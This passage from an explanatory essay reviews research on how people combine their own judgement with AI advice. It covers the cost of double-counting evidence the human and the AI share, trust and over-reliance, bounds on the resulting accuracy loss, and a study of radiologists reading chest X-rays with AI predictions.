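| Bayes-rational person | 47% | 15% | 38% |

The neglectful person gives the AI slightly too little weight. Their mistake is keeping almost full weight on their own estimate even though the AI's estimate already contains most of the same evidence. As a result, the evidence as a whole gets 68% of the weight instead of 53%, and the prior gets too little. This differs from over-reliance, which means giving the AI's advice too much weight relative to one's own evidence.

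For instance, suppose the prior is centred on 100 and both the human's cues and the AI's cues average 110. Allowing for the prior, the human alone would answer 105.0 and the AI alone 105.2. A Bayes-rational person with both averages would answer 105.3, because the two averages mostly reflect the same evidence. The neglectful person treats the agreement as strong confirmation and answers 106.8. They are also overconfident, expecting an average squared error of 0.323 when the true average is 0.517.

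A better AI could not impair the person if there were no prior. The neglectful person would be averaging two estimates, and a weighted average of two unbiased estimates never has a larger expected squared error than the worse of the two. When there is a prior, the person can move too far from it even though both estimates are good. A better AI can impair the person only if the overlap exceeds the boundary between intermediate and high overlap, which is 0.75 here. This boundary falls toward one half as the prior becomes stronger relative to the human's evidence.

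By the formula for when advice helps, an AI with an overlap of 0.85 would need a capability above 1.4 to benefit this person. But at a capability of 1.18, it would already hold all of the person's cues, and any further improvement would lower the overlap. Every AI with an overlap of 0.85 would therefore make this person's estimates worse on average.

### How large the harm can be

Amin and colleagues do not state a maximum for the harm, but one follows from their loss formula. When the overlap is above one half, the neglectful person's loss first rises as the AI becomes more capable and then falls. Setting the derivative with respect to τ_A to zero puts the peak at

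τ_A = (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)/(2λ + 1).

At the peak, the loss is (2λ + 1)²/(8λ) times the loss the human would have alone. This ratio is 1.008 for an overlap of 0.6, 1.042 for 0.75 and 1.072 for 0.85. It reaches 1.125 when the human already knows everything the AI knows. Neglecting the overlap can therefore raise expected squared error by at most 12.5%, or about 6% in the typical size of an error.

The formula is symmetric in the human and the AI, so the neglectful person's loss is also at most 12.5% above the AI's alone. The table shows the losses at an overlap of 0.85, where the human alone always has a loss of 0.500.

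| AI capability | AI alone | With AI, neglecting the overlap | With AI, ideal use | Loss the neglectful person expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.525 | 0.499 | 0.455 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.536 | 0.496 | 0.400 |
| 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.531 | 0.490 | 0.357 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.522 | 0.481 | 0.333 |
| 1.1 | 0.476 | 0.517 | 0.472 | 0.323 |
| 1.18 | 0.459 | 0.513 | 0.459 | 0.315 |

Replacing an AI of capability 0.2 with one of 0.5 makes this person's estimates worse, although the new AI is much more accurate and ideal use of it would give slightly better results. The harm peaks at a capability of about 0.52, and further improvements to the AI reduce it.

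The 12.5% limit applies to squared error when a person consults one AI whose precision they know. It does not cover all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to treat a patient for the rare disease, or a person who consults many AIs that share errors.

### Testing the assumptions

The neglectful person's loss depends only on variances and covariances, so the formula holds even if errors are not normally distributed, as long as the person combines estimates by weighted averaging. Normality ensures that a weighted average is the best possible method. The assumption that cues are independent matters more. If many cues come from the same faulty instrument, the human's and the AI's errors can be correlated even without shared cues. Counting shared cues would then understate the overlap, but the formula still works if one calculates λ from the covariance of the errors.

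#### Knowing how precise the AI is

The neglectful person knows the precision of both estimates, so ignoring the overlap is their only mistake in the model. Other mistakes can do much more damage. Suppose τ_0 = τ_H = 1, and the human believes the AI's precision is 1 when it is actually 0.1. Even with no overlap, the human's expected loss rises from 0.500 without the advice to 1.333 with it.

Underestimating the AI's precision can also offset double-counting. In the example of the better AI, a person who believed the AI was half as precise as it is would have a loss of 0.494, so the advice would help. If they believed it was twice as precise as it is, their loss would be 0.575, which is 15% above their loss alone. The yes-or-no model of Kong and colleagues includes a similar effect through a person's trust in the AI.

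*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that uncertainty about an AI's quality creates a problem even for a rational person. The decision-maker knows how often the AI's estimates agree with their own, because asking the AI is easy. They don't know how close those estimates are to the truth, because finding out may require an expensive experiment. Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can be sure that using the AI will reduce their squared error.

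If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI is known to be at least slightly informative, a cautious rule guarantees a gain. The person works out what they would expect the AI to say given their own estimate, and then moves a small step in the direction of the difference. With positively correlated errors, which is what shared cues produce, a guarantee requires that

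largest possible error covariance < smallest possible covariance between the AI's signal and the truth × share of the variance in the human's estimate that is due to error.

In the example with an overlap of 0.85, the AI's estimate rises by 1 on average when the true value rises by 1. Under Byun and Wilder's condition, the person can guarantee a gain from giving the AI positive weight only if they are sure that this average rise is above 0.925. If it might be lower, they cannot rule out that the two estimates agree mainly because of shared errors. Most users therefore know too little to work out the model's ideal weights.

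Byun and Wilder also compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.216 on 43 social science experiments and 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The ForecastBench figure may not be typical, because both the human and AI forecasts there had larger squared errors than answering 50% every time would give. Asking the model to reason in a contrarian way changed the correlation on the social science experiments to −0.338, but no other prompt they tried made a positive correlation negative on either set.

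#### Whether people neglect the overlap completely

In the model, people ignore the overlap completely, but the typical participant in Bonn made only part of the error that this would produce. Partial awareness of the overlap reduces the harm, and Kong and colleagues include it in their model.

People may also respond to advice in ways that don't resemble double-counting. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 US residents looked at photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. This gave 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

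Participants hardly changed their beliefs when the AI confirmed a strong view. On average, "over 21" had no detectable effect on people who already gave that answer a probability above about 62%. Participants changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a strong view, whether or not they knew how accurate it was. A person who treats the AI as an independent source should become more confident when it agrees with them, which is how the neglectful person in the example ended up at 106.8.

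Kovach and colleagues compared several rules for how beliefs change. A flexible version of Bayes' rule that ignores any dependence between the person's evidence and the AI's captured 42% of the predictable variation in average responses. A simpler rule captured 91%. Under that rule, people ignore advice they already agree with, and otherwise move a little more than halfway towards 50%. But the version of Bayes' rule described about a third of individual participants better than a more flexible form of the simpler rule did.

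This is evidence against the model as a general description of how people use AI advice, but it comes from a different kind of task. Someone who already agrees with a recommendation of "over" or "under" has little to adjust, while a numerical estimate can differ from theirs even when both support the same answer. The human and the AI also judged the same photograph, so ignoring the AI's agreement may often have been close to correct.

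#### Whether people learn

In the model, the neglectful person never improves, however many cases they see. In principle, they could find the right weights without thinking about overlap, by using a record of their own estimates, the AI's estimates and the true values to work out which combination had been most accurate. In the example, the right weights are 47% on the prior, 15% on their own estimate and 38% on the AI's.

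Most experiments give people little chance to do this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten studies had conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. Without this feedback, the human with the AI tended to do 0.17 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, while with feedback they tended to do 0.12 better.

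Neither average was clearly different from zero, and no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The averages also compare performance with the better of the human and the AI, so they do not show whether feedback prevents impairment.

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned over repeated cases to predict from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right. Users who learn this way find out how reliable the AI is, which the neglectful person in the model already knows, but not how much of the AI's evidence they have already counted. The traders in Bonn saw the true value after every round and still neglected the shared source, which suggests that this overlap is harder to learn.

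### Is automation inevitable?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI becomes more capable, unless people get better at using it, meaning that the AI alone will eventually be more accurate than either the human alone or the human with the AI. This conclusion depends on people continuing to misuse the advice, because a Bayes-rational person with the AI would never do worse than the AI alone.

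Whether the AI can reach the automation threshold also depends on how much of the person's evidence it can access. The threshold is finite for any overlap above zero, but the AI's capability is limited by the cues it can access. By the condition derived above, the AI alone cannot outperform the person with the AI unless it has more than half of that person's cues. If at least half of what a doctor knows about a patient never enters any record or instrument the AI can use, the AI will never reach the threshold, even if the doctor neglects the overlap completely.

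For example, suppose a doctor has 200 cues, 100 from the patient's records and 100 from talking to and examining the patient. An AI has learned all 1,000 cues available to it, including the 100 from the records. With τ_0 = τ_H = 1, the AI's capability is 5. Its expected loss is 0.167, compared with 0.500 for the doctor alone. With the AI's advice, the doctor's expected loss is 0.163, slightly better than the AI alone, even though the doctor double-counts the records.

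Now suppose cameras and microphones in the examination room give the AI another 80 of the doctor's cues. The AI's loss when it decides alone falls to 0.156, while the doctor's loss when using its advice rises to 0.168. The AI should now decide alone, unless the doctor learns to stop counting the same evidence twice.

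## Answering a yes-or-no question with AI advice

People often use AI advice to choose between two answers, such as whether a patient has a disease or whether a claim is true. Kong and colleagues model these choices with the same kind of shared cues. They also allow for people who correct for part of the overlap, or who trust the AI too little or too much. They measure accuracy, the share of questions a person answers correctly, and with this measure the result differs from the one for estimates. When yes and no are equally likely beforehand, double-counting can lower a person's accuracy only if the AI is less accurate than the person.

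### Evidence as log-odds

In the model, the logarithm of a cue's likelihood ratio measures how strongly the cue favours yes or no. The human's evidence, ℓ_H, is the sum of these values over the human's cues, and the AI's evidence, ℓ_A, is the sum over the AI's cues. We assume for now that the prior odds are even, so each sum is also a posterior log-odds. A positive sum favours yes, and a sum of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1 for yes, or a probability of 88%.

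The capability τ is the average strength of the evidence in favour of the correct answer. Because cues are noisy, the evidence varies around this average with a variance of 2τ. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average divided by the standard deviation, which comes to √(τ/2), and

accuracy = Φ(√(τ/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A capability of 0.3 gives an accuracy of 65.1%, a capability of 1 gives 76.0% and a capability of 2 gives 84.1%.

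Kong and colleagues assume that the AI conveys its log-odds in full, for instance by stating a probability. A "yes" or "no" alone would convey less information.

### Awareness and trust

The person adds up the two bodies of evidence with weights w_H and w_A, and answers yes if w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A is positive. The weights depend on correlation awareness α, the share of the overlap that the person allows for, and on trust β, the factor by which they scale the AI's evidence:

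w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A).

A Bayes-rational person has α = 1 and β = 1. Someone who neglects the overlap completely has α = 0, so the weights are 1 and β regardless of the true overlap.

Trust is an exponent applied to the AI's odds. If the AI's evidence is 4 to 1 in favour of yes, a person with a trust of 0.5 treats it as 2 to 1, and a person with a trust of 2 treats it as 16 to 1. Kong and colleagues model trust as a habit rather than a belief about the AI's capability, because a well-calibrated probability already reflects how much the AI knows. If yes is correct in 80% of the cases where the AI gives it a probability of 80%, the person doesn't need to know how capable the AI is in general.

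The signal-to-noise ratio of the weighted sum is

r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2w_H w_A λτ_A)),

and the person's accuracy is Φ(r). The last term under the root comes from the shared cues, whose errors push both bodies of evidence in the same direction. Doubling both weights leaves r unchanged, so accuracy depends only on the ratio of the weights. The overall size of the weights affects how confident the person is but not which answer they choose.

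### When neglecting the overlap lowers accuracy

For someone who neglects the overlap completely, the squared signal-to-noise ratio becomes

r² = (τ_H + βτ_A)² / (2(τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A)).

The human alone has a squared ratio of τ_H/2. Multiplying out the comparison and cancelling common terms shows that the advice helps if βτ_A is greater than (β + 2λ − 2)τ_H. Impairment therefore requires two things:

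λ > 1 − β/2 and τ_A < τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β.

If a person takes the AI's evidence at face value (β = 1), the advice makes their decisions worse only if the overlap is above one half and the AI's capability is below τ_H(2λ − 1). Amin and colleagues' threshold for squared error reduces to the same expression when there is no prior.

For example, suppose the human has a capability of 1 and a trust of 1, and the overlap is 0.9. The human alone is right 76.0% of the time. Advice from an AI that is right 58.8% of the time lowers the human's accuracy to 75.4%. Advice from a better AI, one that is right 65.1% of the time, lowers it slightly more, to 75.1%, although ideal use of that advice would give 76.1%.

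| AI capability | AI alone | Human with AI, neglecting the overlap | Human with AI, ideal use | Ideal weight on the AI relative to oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 1 |
| 1.1 | 77.1% | 76.9% | 77.1% | 10 |

The harm comes from weighting cues unevenly. Suppose a person has 100 equally good cues and an AI has 30 of the same cues and no others. The best method is to give all 100 cues equal weight. A person who adds the AI's evidence to their own counts 30 cues twice and 70 once, so the errors in those 30 cues have too much influence. If the AI had all 100 cues, the person would count every cue twice, so the weights would be equal and the person would give the same answers as without the AI.

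### Where each decision-maker is most accurate

The AI alone does better than the neglectful person with the AI if its capability is above

τ_auto = τ_H × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ).

Kong and colleagues plot the results with the AI's capability on the horizontal axis and the overlap on the vertical axis. When β = 1, impairment is a wedge on the left that starts at an overlap of one half, where only a nearly worthless AI does harm. The wedge widens as the overlap rises, and at complete overlap it covers every AI weaker than the human. The automation region is on the right, and its boundary moves left as the overlap rises. The AI has to be 1.62 times as capable as the human to reach that boundary at an overlap of 0.5, but only 1.07 times at 0.9. Complementarity lies between them and narrows to a single point at complete overlap, where the human and the AI have identical evidence.

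More trust raises both boundaries. At an overlap of 0.9, an AI impairs a person with a trust of 0.5 if its capability is below 0.60 times the person's. For a person with a trust of 1.5, that boundary is 0.87 times. At an overlap of 0.5, automation begins when the AI's capability is 1.41 times the human's for the first person and 1.72 times for the second. A wider range of weak AIs therefore impairs a person with more trust, but that person also benefits more from a strong AI.

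As in the estimation model, Kong and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, because the AI always reaches the threshold before it has all of the human's cues. With β = 1, the AI must again have more than half of those cues to do better alone, but it can need fewer when trust is lower. If a person's trust is 0.25 and there is no overlap, an AI more than twice as capable as the person does better alone because the person wastes most of its evidence, not because they double-count it.

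### An exact definition of over-reliance

Researchers usually define over-reliance by outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are easy to count, but even a Bayes-rational person will sometimes do one or the other. Suppose an AI has all of a person's evidence and more, and is right 84.1% of the time. The person does best by always following it, which means accepting all its mistakes.

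The model makes it possible to define over-reliance by weights instead. Dividing w_A by w_H for a Bayes-rational person gives the ideal weight on the AI relative to oneself:

τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λτ_A).

The weight that the AI's evidence should get, relative to the human's own, is the share of the AI's cues that the human lacks divided by the share of the human's cues that the AI lacks. Suppose the human has 100 cues and the AI has 30, with 27 in common. The human lacks 3 of the AI's 30 cues (10%), and the AI lacks 73 of the human's 100 (73%), so the AI's evidence should get 0.10/0.73, or about 0.14, of the weight that the human gives their own.

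A person over-relies on the AI if their relative weight is above the ideal and under-relies if it is below. Someone who neglects the overlap has a relative weight of β. If β = 1 and there is any overlap, they over-rely on an AI that is weaker than they are and under-rely on one that is stronger. In the table, the neglectful person gives the weakest AI nine times its ideal relative weight and the strongest AI a tenth of its ideal relative weight.

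Over-reliance is necessary for impairment in this model but not sufficient. Accuracy rises as the relative weight goes from zero to the ideal and falls after that. It drops below the human's own accuracy only when the relative weight exceeds

2τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − τ_A),

which is always at least twice the ideal. With the AI that is right 65.1% of the time, the ideal is 0.14 and harm begins at 0.29. With an AI of capability 0.9, a neglectful person still gives the AI about twice its ideal weight, yet does better with it than without it.

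Partial awareness of the overlap helps. If the person in the example allows for half of it, their accuracy with the 65.1% AI rises from 75.1% to 75.7%, which is still below 76.0%. They would have to allow for about 87% to avoid impairment. The median participant in the Bonn experiment allowed for about a third.

### How much accuracy a person can lose

Let c = β + 2λ. If the AI's capability could take any value, the neglectful person's squared signal-to-noise ratio would be lowest, relative to the human's own, when βτ_A/τ_H = 1 − 2/c. Substituting this into the formula gives

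lowest r² = 4(c − 1)/c² × (the human's own r²),

provided that c is above 2, since otherwise no AI does harm.

At β = 1, the worst case is complete overlap with c = 3, where the factor is 8/9. The AI then has a third of the human's cues, so if the human has 99 cues, 33 of them are counted twice. This raises the average strength of the evidence by a factor of 4/3 but doubles its variance, so the factor is (4/3)²/2 = 8/9. The same calculation for squared error without a prior gives a loss 9/8 times as large as the human's own, which is the 12.5% limit in the estimation model.

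The accuracy lost to double-counting depends on the human's capability. The loss is small for very weak humans, who are close to guessing either way, and for very strong ones, who are almost always right. It is greatest when a human who is right 84.8% of the time alone consults an AI that is right 72.4% of the time. Double-counting lowers this person's accuracy to 83.4%, so a person who takes the AI's evidence at face value loses at most about 1.4 percentage points.

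Overtrust removes this limit. The table shows the worst case at complete overlap for different levels of trust.

| Trust | Lowest r² as a share of the human's own | Largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 89% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 49% | 8.5 |

As trust grows without limit, the person ends up following the AI regardless of their own evidence, and a nearly worthless AI can make even an excellent decision-maker do little better than guessing. This can happen without any overlap. The factor depends only on β + 2λ, so a person with a trust of 3 and no overlap has the same worst case as one with a trust of 1 and complete overlap.

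### Why a better AI does no harm at even odds

The threshold for impairment also equals τ_H × (1 − 2(1 − λ)/β), which is never above τ_H. At even odds, an AI at least as capable as the human therefore cannot impair them, regardless of how much they trust it or how large the overlap is. In this model, the human with the AI is always at least as accurate as the weaker of the two.

In the estimation model, an AI with a capability of 1.1 and an overlap of 0.85 makes the estimates of a person with a capability of 1 worse. With the same numbers, however, the AI raises the person's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 76.0% to 77.2%.

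The difference comes from where the prior lies. The person making an estimate moved too far from the prior, which added to the error. With a yes-or-no question at even odds, the prior is on the boundary between the two answers, so exaggerating evidence that favours yes still leads to yes. Suppose the human and the AI have equal capabilities and an overlap of 0.9, and each has log-odds of 1 in favour of yes. The correct probability is 74%. A person who neglects the overlap puts it at 88% but gives the same answer.

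The exaggeration matters if someone uses the probability itself. Kong and colleagues also consider log loss, a score that penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it was. In one example, the human and the AI each have a capability of 1 and their overlap is 0.9. If the human neglects the overlap, the AI's advice still improves their accuracy from 76.0% to 76.6%, but it worsens their average log loss from 0.492 to 0.548. A slightly stronger AI would also improve accuracy and worsen log loss, since both measures change smoothly with its capability.

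### When one answer is more likely beforehand

When the prior odds are uneven, overconfidence can change the answer. Suppose yes has a prior probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The human and the AI are equally capable, their overlap is 0.95, and each finds evidence of 4 to 1 against yes. A person who ignores the overlap multiplies the two and gets 16 to 1 against, which outweighs the prior, so they answer no. But because the two findings rest mostly on the same evidence, together they amount to only about 4.1 to 1 against, and the probability of yes is still 68%.

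Kong and colleagues extend their model to uneven odds in an appendix. The person adds the prior log-odds to the weighted sum, and accuracy is

π × Φ((m + p)/s) + (1 − π) × Φ((m − p)/s),

where π is the prior probability of yes, p is the prior log-odds, and m and s are the average strength and the standard deviation of the weighted sum. The two terms are the chances of being right when the answer is yes and when it is no. The table applies this formula to a neglectful person with a capability of 1 and a trust of 1, who consults a slightly better AI, with a capability of 1.05 and an overlap of 0.95.

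| Prior probability of yes | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, neglecting the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.0% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| 70% | 79.6% | 80.0% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 88.7% |
| 98% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.7% |

When the prior probability of yes is 90%, the better AI lowers this person's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, compared with at most 1.4 at even odds. They would do better to ignore all the evidence and always answer yes, since they would then be right 90% of the time.

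Kong and colleagues prove that uneven odds can only enlarge the regions of impairment and automation. If a neglectful person does no better with the AI than alone at even odds, the same holds at any other odds. Kong and colleagues also map all the regions for odds that are not too uneven. At these odds, complementarity disappears before the overlap is complete. Above the level of overlap where it disappears, a neglectful person is less accurate with an equally capable AI than without it. Accuracy changes smoothly with the AI's capability, so the same must be true with an AI that is slightly better than the person.

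Even moderate overlap can make the human's decisions worse. With a prior of 90% and a capability of 1 for both the human and the AI, the formula predicts impairment at any overlap above about 0.47.

Uneven stakes have the same effect as uneven odds. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor should treat whenever the odds of disease are above 1 to 9. If the prior odds are 1 to 9, the doctor starts with no preference between treating and not treating, and the results for even odds apply, with the two kinds of mistake weighted by how bad they are. If the prior odds are even, the doctor starts out strongly favoring treatment, and double-counting evidence against the disease can lead them to wrongly withhold it.

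### If the evidence is not normally distributed

The small limit on harm at even odds also depends on the bell-shaped distribution of the evidence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, drop this assumption. They assume only that each party's probabilities are calibrated, so that yes is correct in 80% of the cases where that party gives it an 80% chance. They show that a fixed rule for turning two such probabilities into one answer will never do worse than the less accurate party only if it follows the same party essentially every time. The one exception is that the rule can safely switch to the other party when that party is completely certain, because nothing the first party knows could then change the answer.

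A small example shows how adding log-odds can fail. Consider 100 cases of these three kinds.

| Human's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Cases | Cases where yes is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 40% | 25 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 25 | 10 |

The human and the AI are both calibrated. Each gives yes a probability of 80% in 75 cases, of which 60 are yes, and 40% in the other 25, of which 10 are yes. Each alone is right in 75 of the 100 cases. Adding another 100 cases with yes and no swapped makes the prior odds even.

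A person who treats the two probabilities as independent adds the log-odds. In all three rows the sum favours yes, because 80% is stronger evidence for yes than 40% is against it. So the person always answers yes and is right in 70 cases out of 100, five fewer than either party alone. In Kong and colleagues' model, an equally accurate AI could not make the person less accurate at even odds. The best rule for these cases is to answer yes only when both parties favour it, which is right 80 times out of 100. But finding this rule requires knowing how often yes is correct when the two parties disagree.

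De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, consider someone who knows how good each source is but not how the sources are correlated. They look for the rule that guarantees the highest average payoff whatever the correlation. When there are two possible states and two possible actions, that rule is to use the best source and ignore the rest.

In their example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. A treatment is worth 30 for a Covid patient and −20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, so treating everyone with a cough is worth an average of 8.5 across all patients. Fever is more common with flu, so it is also informative, but no rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5.

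For a human and an AI, this result supports letting the more accurate one decide alone if the goal is to protect against the worst case. Anyone who has measured how the human's and the AI's errors are related can do better than this rule.

### Why some undertrust protects

A person who neglects the overlap gives a weaker AI too much weight. Undertrust reduces that weight, so the two errors can cancel. The table again uses the human with a capability of 1, the AI that is right 65.1% of the time, an overlap of 0.9 and even odds. In every row, the person neglects the overlap completely.

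| Trust | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 76.1% |
| 0.29 | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% |
| 1 | 75.1% |
| 2 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 70.1% |

If this person's trust equals the ideal relative weight, 0.14, they give the same answers as a Bayes-rational person without knowing anything about the overlap. Undertrust also raises the overlap needed for impairment, which is 1 − β/2. Kong and colleagues estimate a trust of 0.285 for workers answering exam questions with an AI. At that level, an AI would need an overlap of at least about 0.86 to impair a person at even odds.

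The protection helps only when the AI is weak. Suppose the AI has a capability of 2 and an overlap of 0.3, so it is right 84.1% of the time alone. A neglectful person with a capability of 1 and a trust of 1 is right 85.0% of the time with this AI. With a trust of 0.5, they are right only 83.5% of the time, which is worse than the AI does alone. The ideal relative weight for this AI is 1.75, and the neglectful person would need to exaggerate its evidence to reach that weight.

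Undertrust is therefore hard to recommend as a general habit. Telling people to be sceptical of AI would help in the first case but hurt in the second, and someone who has learned how much to discount an AI's advice may discount it by the wrong amount after an upgrade. Kong and colleagues argue that the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task, and that taking the AI's evidence at face value is not always best.

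### Splitting the loss into two costs

Kong and colleagues compare a person's accuracy with that of a Bayes-rational person who has the same evidence, and split the difference into two parts. Write A(α, β) for accuracy at a given awareness and trust. Then

neglect cost = A(1, 1) − A(α, 1)

undertrust cost = A(α, 1) − A(α, β).

The undertrust cost is what the person would gain by raising their trust to 1 while still misjudging the overlap. The neglect cost is what they would then gain by correctly allowing for the overlap. The two costs always add up to the total loss.

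For the person with a trust of 0.5 and the AI with a capability of 2, the total loss is 1.7 percentage points, from 85.3% with ideal use to 83.5%. This consists of a neglect cost of 0.3 points and an undertrust cost of 1.4. With the weaker AI and an overlap of 0.9, the same person has a neglect cost of 1.0 and an undertrust cost of −0.7, which means that their undertrust reduces their total loss. Kong and colleagues prove that the undertrust cost cannot be negative if trust is at most 1 and the AI is at least as capable as the human.

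The sizes of the two parts depend on which error one corrects first. Suppose the AI has capability 2 and the person learns to allow for the overlap while their trust stays at 0.5. Their accuracy rises by 1.2 points, and raising their trust to 1 afterwards adds only 0.5, so neglect looks like the larger problem in this order. This is because a person who allows for their overlap with a stronger AI puts less weight on their own evidence, which raises the AI's relative weight and partly corrects the undertrust. A small loss from neglect therefore doesn't show that teaching people about overlap would help them only a little.

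*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar split for people who choose between their own answer and the AI's. It separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Kong and colleagues suggest that trust explains the overall level of reliance and that awareness explains how well people pick the cases. But in their own model, at even odds, awareness and trust affect a person's answers only through the relative weight on the AI, so a person who neglects the overlap and one who distrusts the AI can give identical answers to every question. To tell them apart, a researcher has to see how people's weights change between AIs that differ in overlap.

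## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

A radiologist and an AI that read the same chest X-ray share much of their evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They inferred from the answers how much weight the radiologists gave the AI and whether they accounted for this overlap. The first version, published under the same title (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), covered 180 radiologists. As of December 2025, *Econometrica* had asked for a revision but had not yet accepted the paper, according to Agarwal's CV (2025).

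### How the experiment worked

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospital system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 Stanford system trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several conditions. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. They used a slider to state how likely each condition was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

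One group of 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 with each combination of information, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 each read X-rays from 60 patients with all four combinations, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 each read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI prediction and then again with it. The evidence on double-counting comes from the 68 radiologists in the last two groups, because we can compare the same reader's answers about the same patient with different information.

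Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital assessed every patient's X-ray and history. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with those specialists.

By this standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by how likely they were to have a finding. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it rated the first higher 85% of the time. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading did so 88% of the time, so the radiologists' readings added information. But when Agarwal and colleagues based the correct answer on the other participants' unaided assessments instead of the specialists', the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists.

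### No gain on average

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probabilities were about 18% closer to the AI's but no more accurate on average. The gap between a radiologist's probability and the correct answer, counted as 1 for present and 0 for absent, averaged 0.226 without the AI or the clinical history. The AI's predictions raised this gap by 0.003, with a margin of error from a 2% decrease to a 5% increase. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the gap by 4%. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

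Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data by converting each probability into a yes or no. Across all 15 judgements for which the AI made predictions, accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it.

One robustness check does show harm on average. When the correct answer came from other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the AI's predictions increased the gap by 0.019, or about 9%. However, this check is biased against the AI, because the unaided radiologists who set the correct answer may share mistakes that the AI does not make. A reader who moves towards the AI therefore tends to move away from their answer, even when the AI is right.

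### Confident and uncertain predictions

The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%. They became less accurate when its predictions were uncertain, between about 20% and 60%, and their recommendations agreed with the specialists less often. Agarwal and colleagues show the size of these effects in charts, without exact figures. The 2023 version reported gains whenever the AI's predictions were confident, but the 2026 version shows a clear gain only for confident predictions that a finding is absent. Few patients had predictions above 80%.

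A larger gap does not by itself prove that the readers made an error. Suppose a finding is present in 40% of a group of patients. A reader who wrongly says 5% for all of them has an average gap of 0.41, while one who correctly says 40% has a gap of 0.48. An uncertain prediction could therefore increase the gap even for a Bayes-rational reader. The evidence for an error is that Agarwal and colleagues estimated what a Bayes-rational reader would have said about the same patients and found that this reader's gap would have shrunk.

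They also sorted the cases by how confident the radiologist had been without the AI. The AI helped when the radiologist had been uncertain and hurt when the radiologist had been sure that a finding was absent. This pattern is weaker evidence because chance alone would produce something similar. A radiologist who is unusually sure the first time will tend to be less sure on a second reading, with or without an AI. If the finding is absent, as it usually is, the second reading then looks worse.

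### Inferring the errors from reported probabilities

The radiologists' evidence did overlap with the AI's. Among patients with the same correct answer, radiologists who had not seen the AI's predictions gave higher probabilities when the AI's were higher. To find out what the readers did about this, Agarwal and colleagues used the equation

log-odds with the AI = d × own log-odds + b × evidence from the AI.

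The weight b is a radiologist's trust in the AI, and d is the weight they give their own reading. A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence the AI adds to what they already know.

1. A radiologist's probability without the AI gives their own log-odds for that patient.
2. For a reader who ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence is the difference between the log-odds implied by its prediction and the log-odds implied by how common the finding is.
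3. For a reader who allows for the overlap, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the correct answer from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions together. The difference between this model's log-odds and the radiologist's own is what the AI should add.
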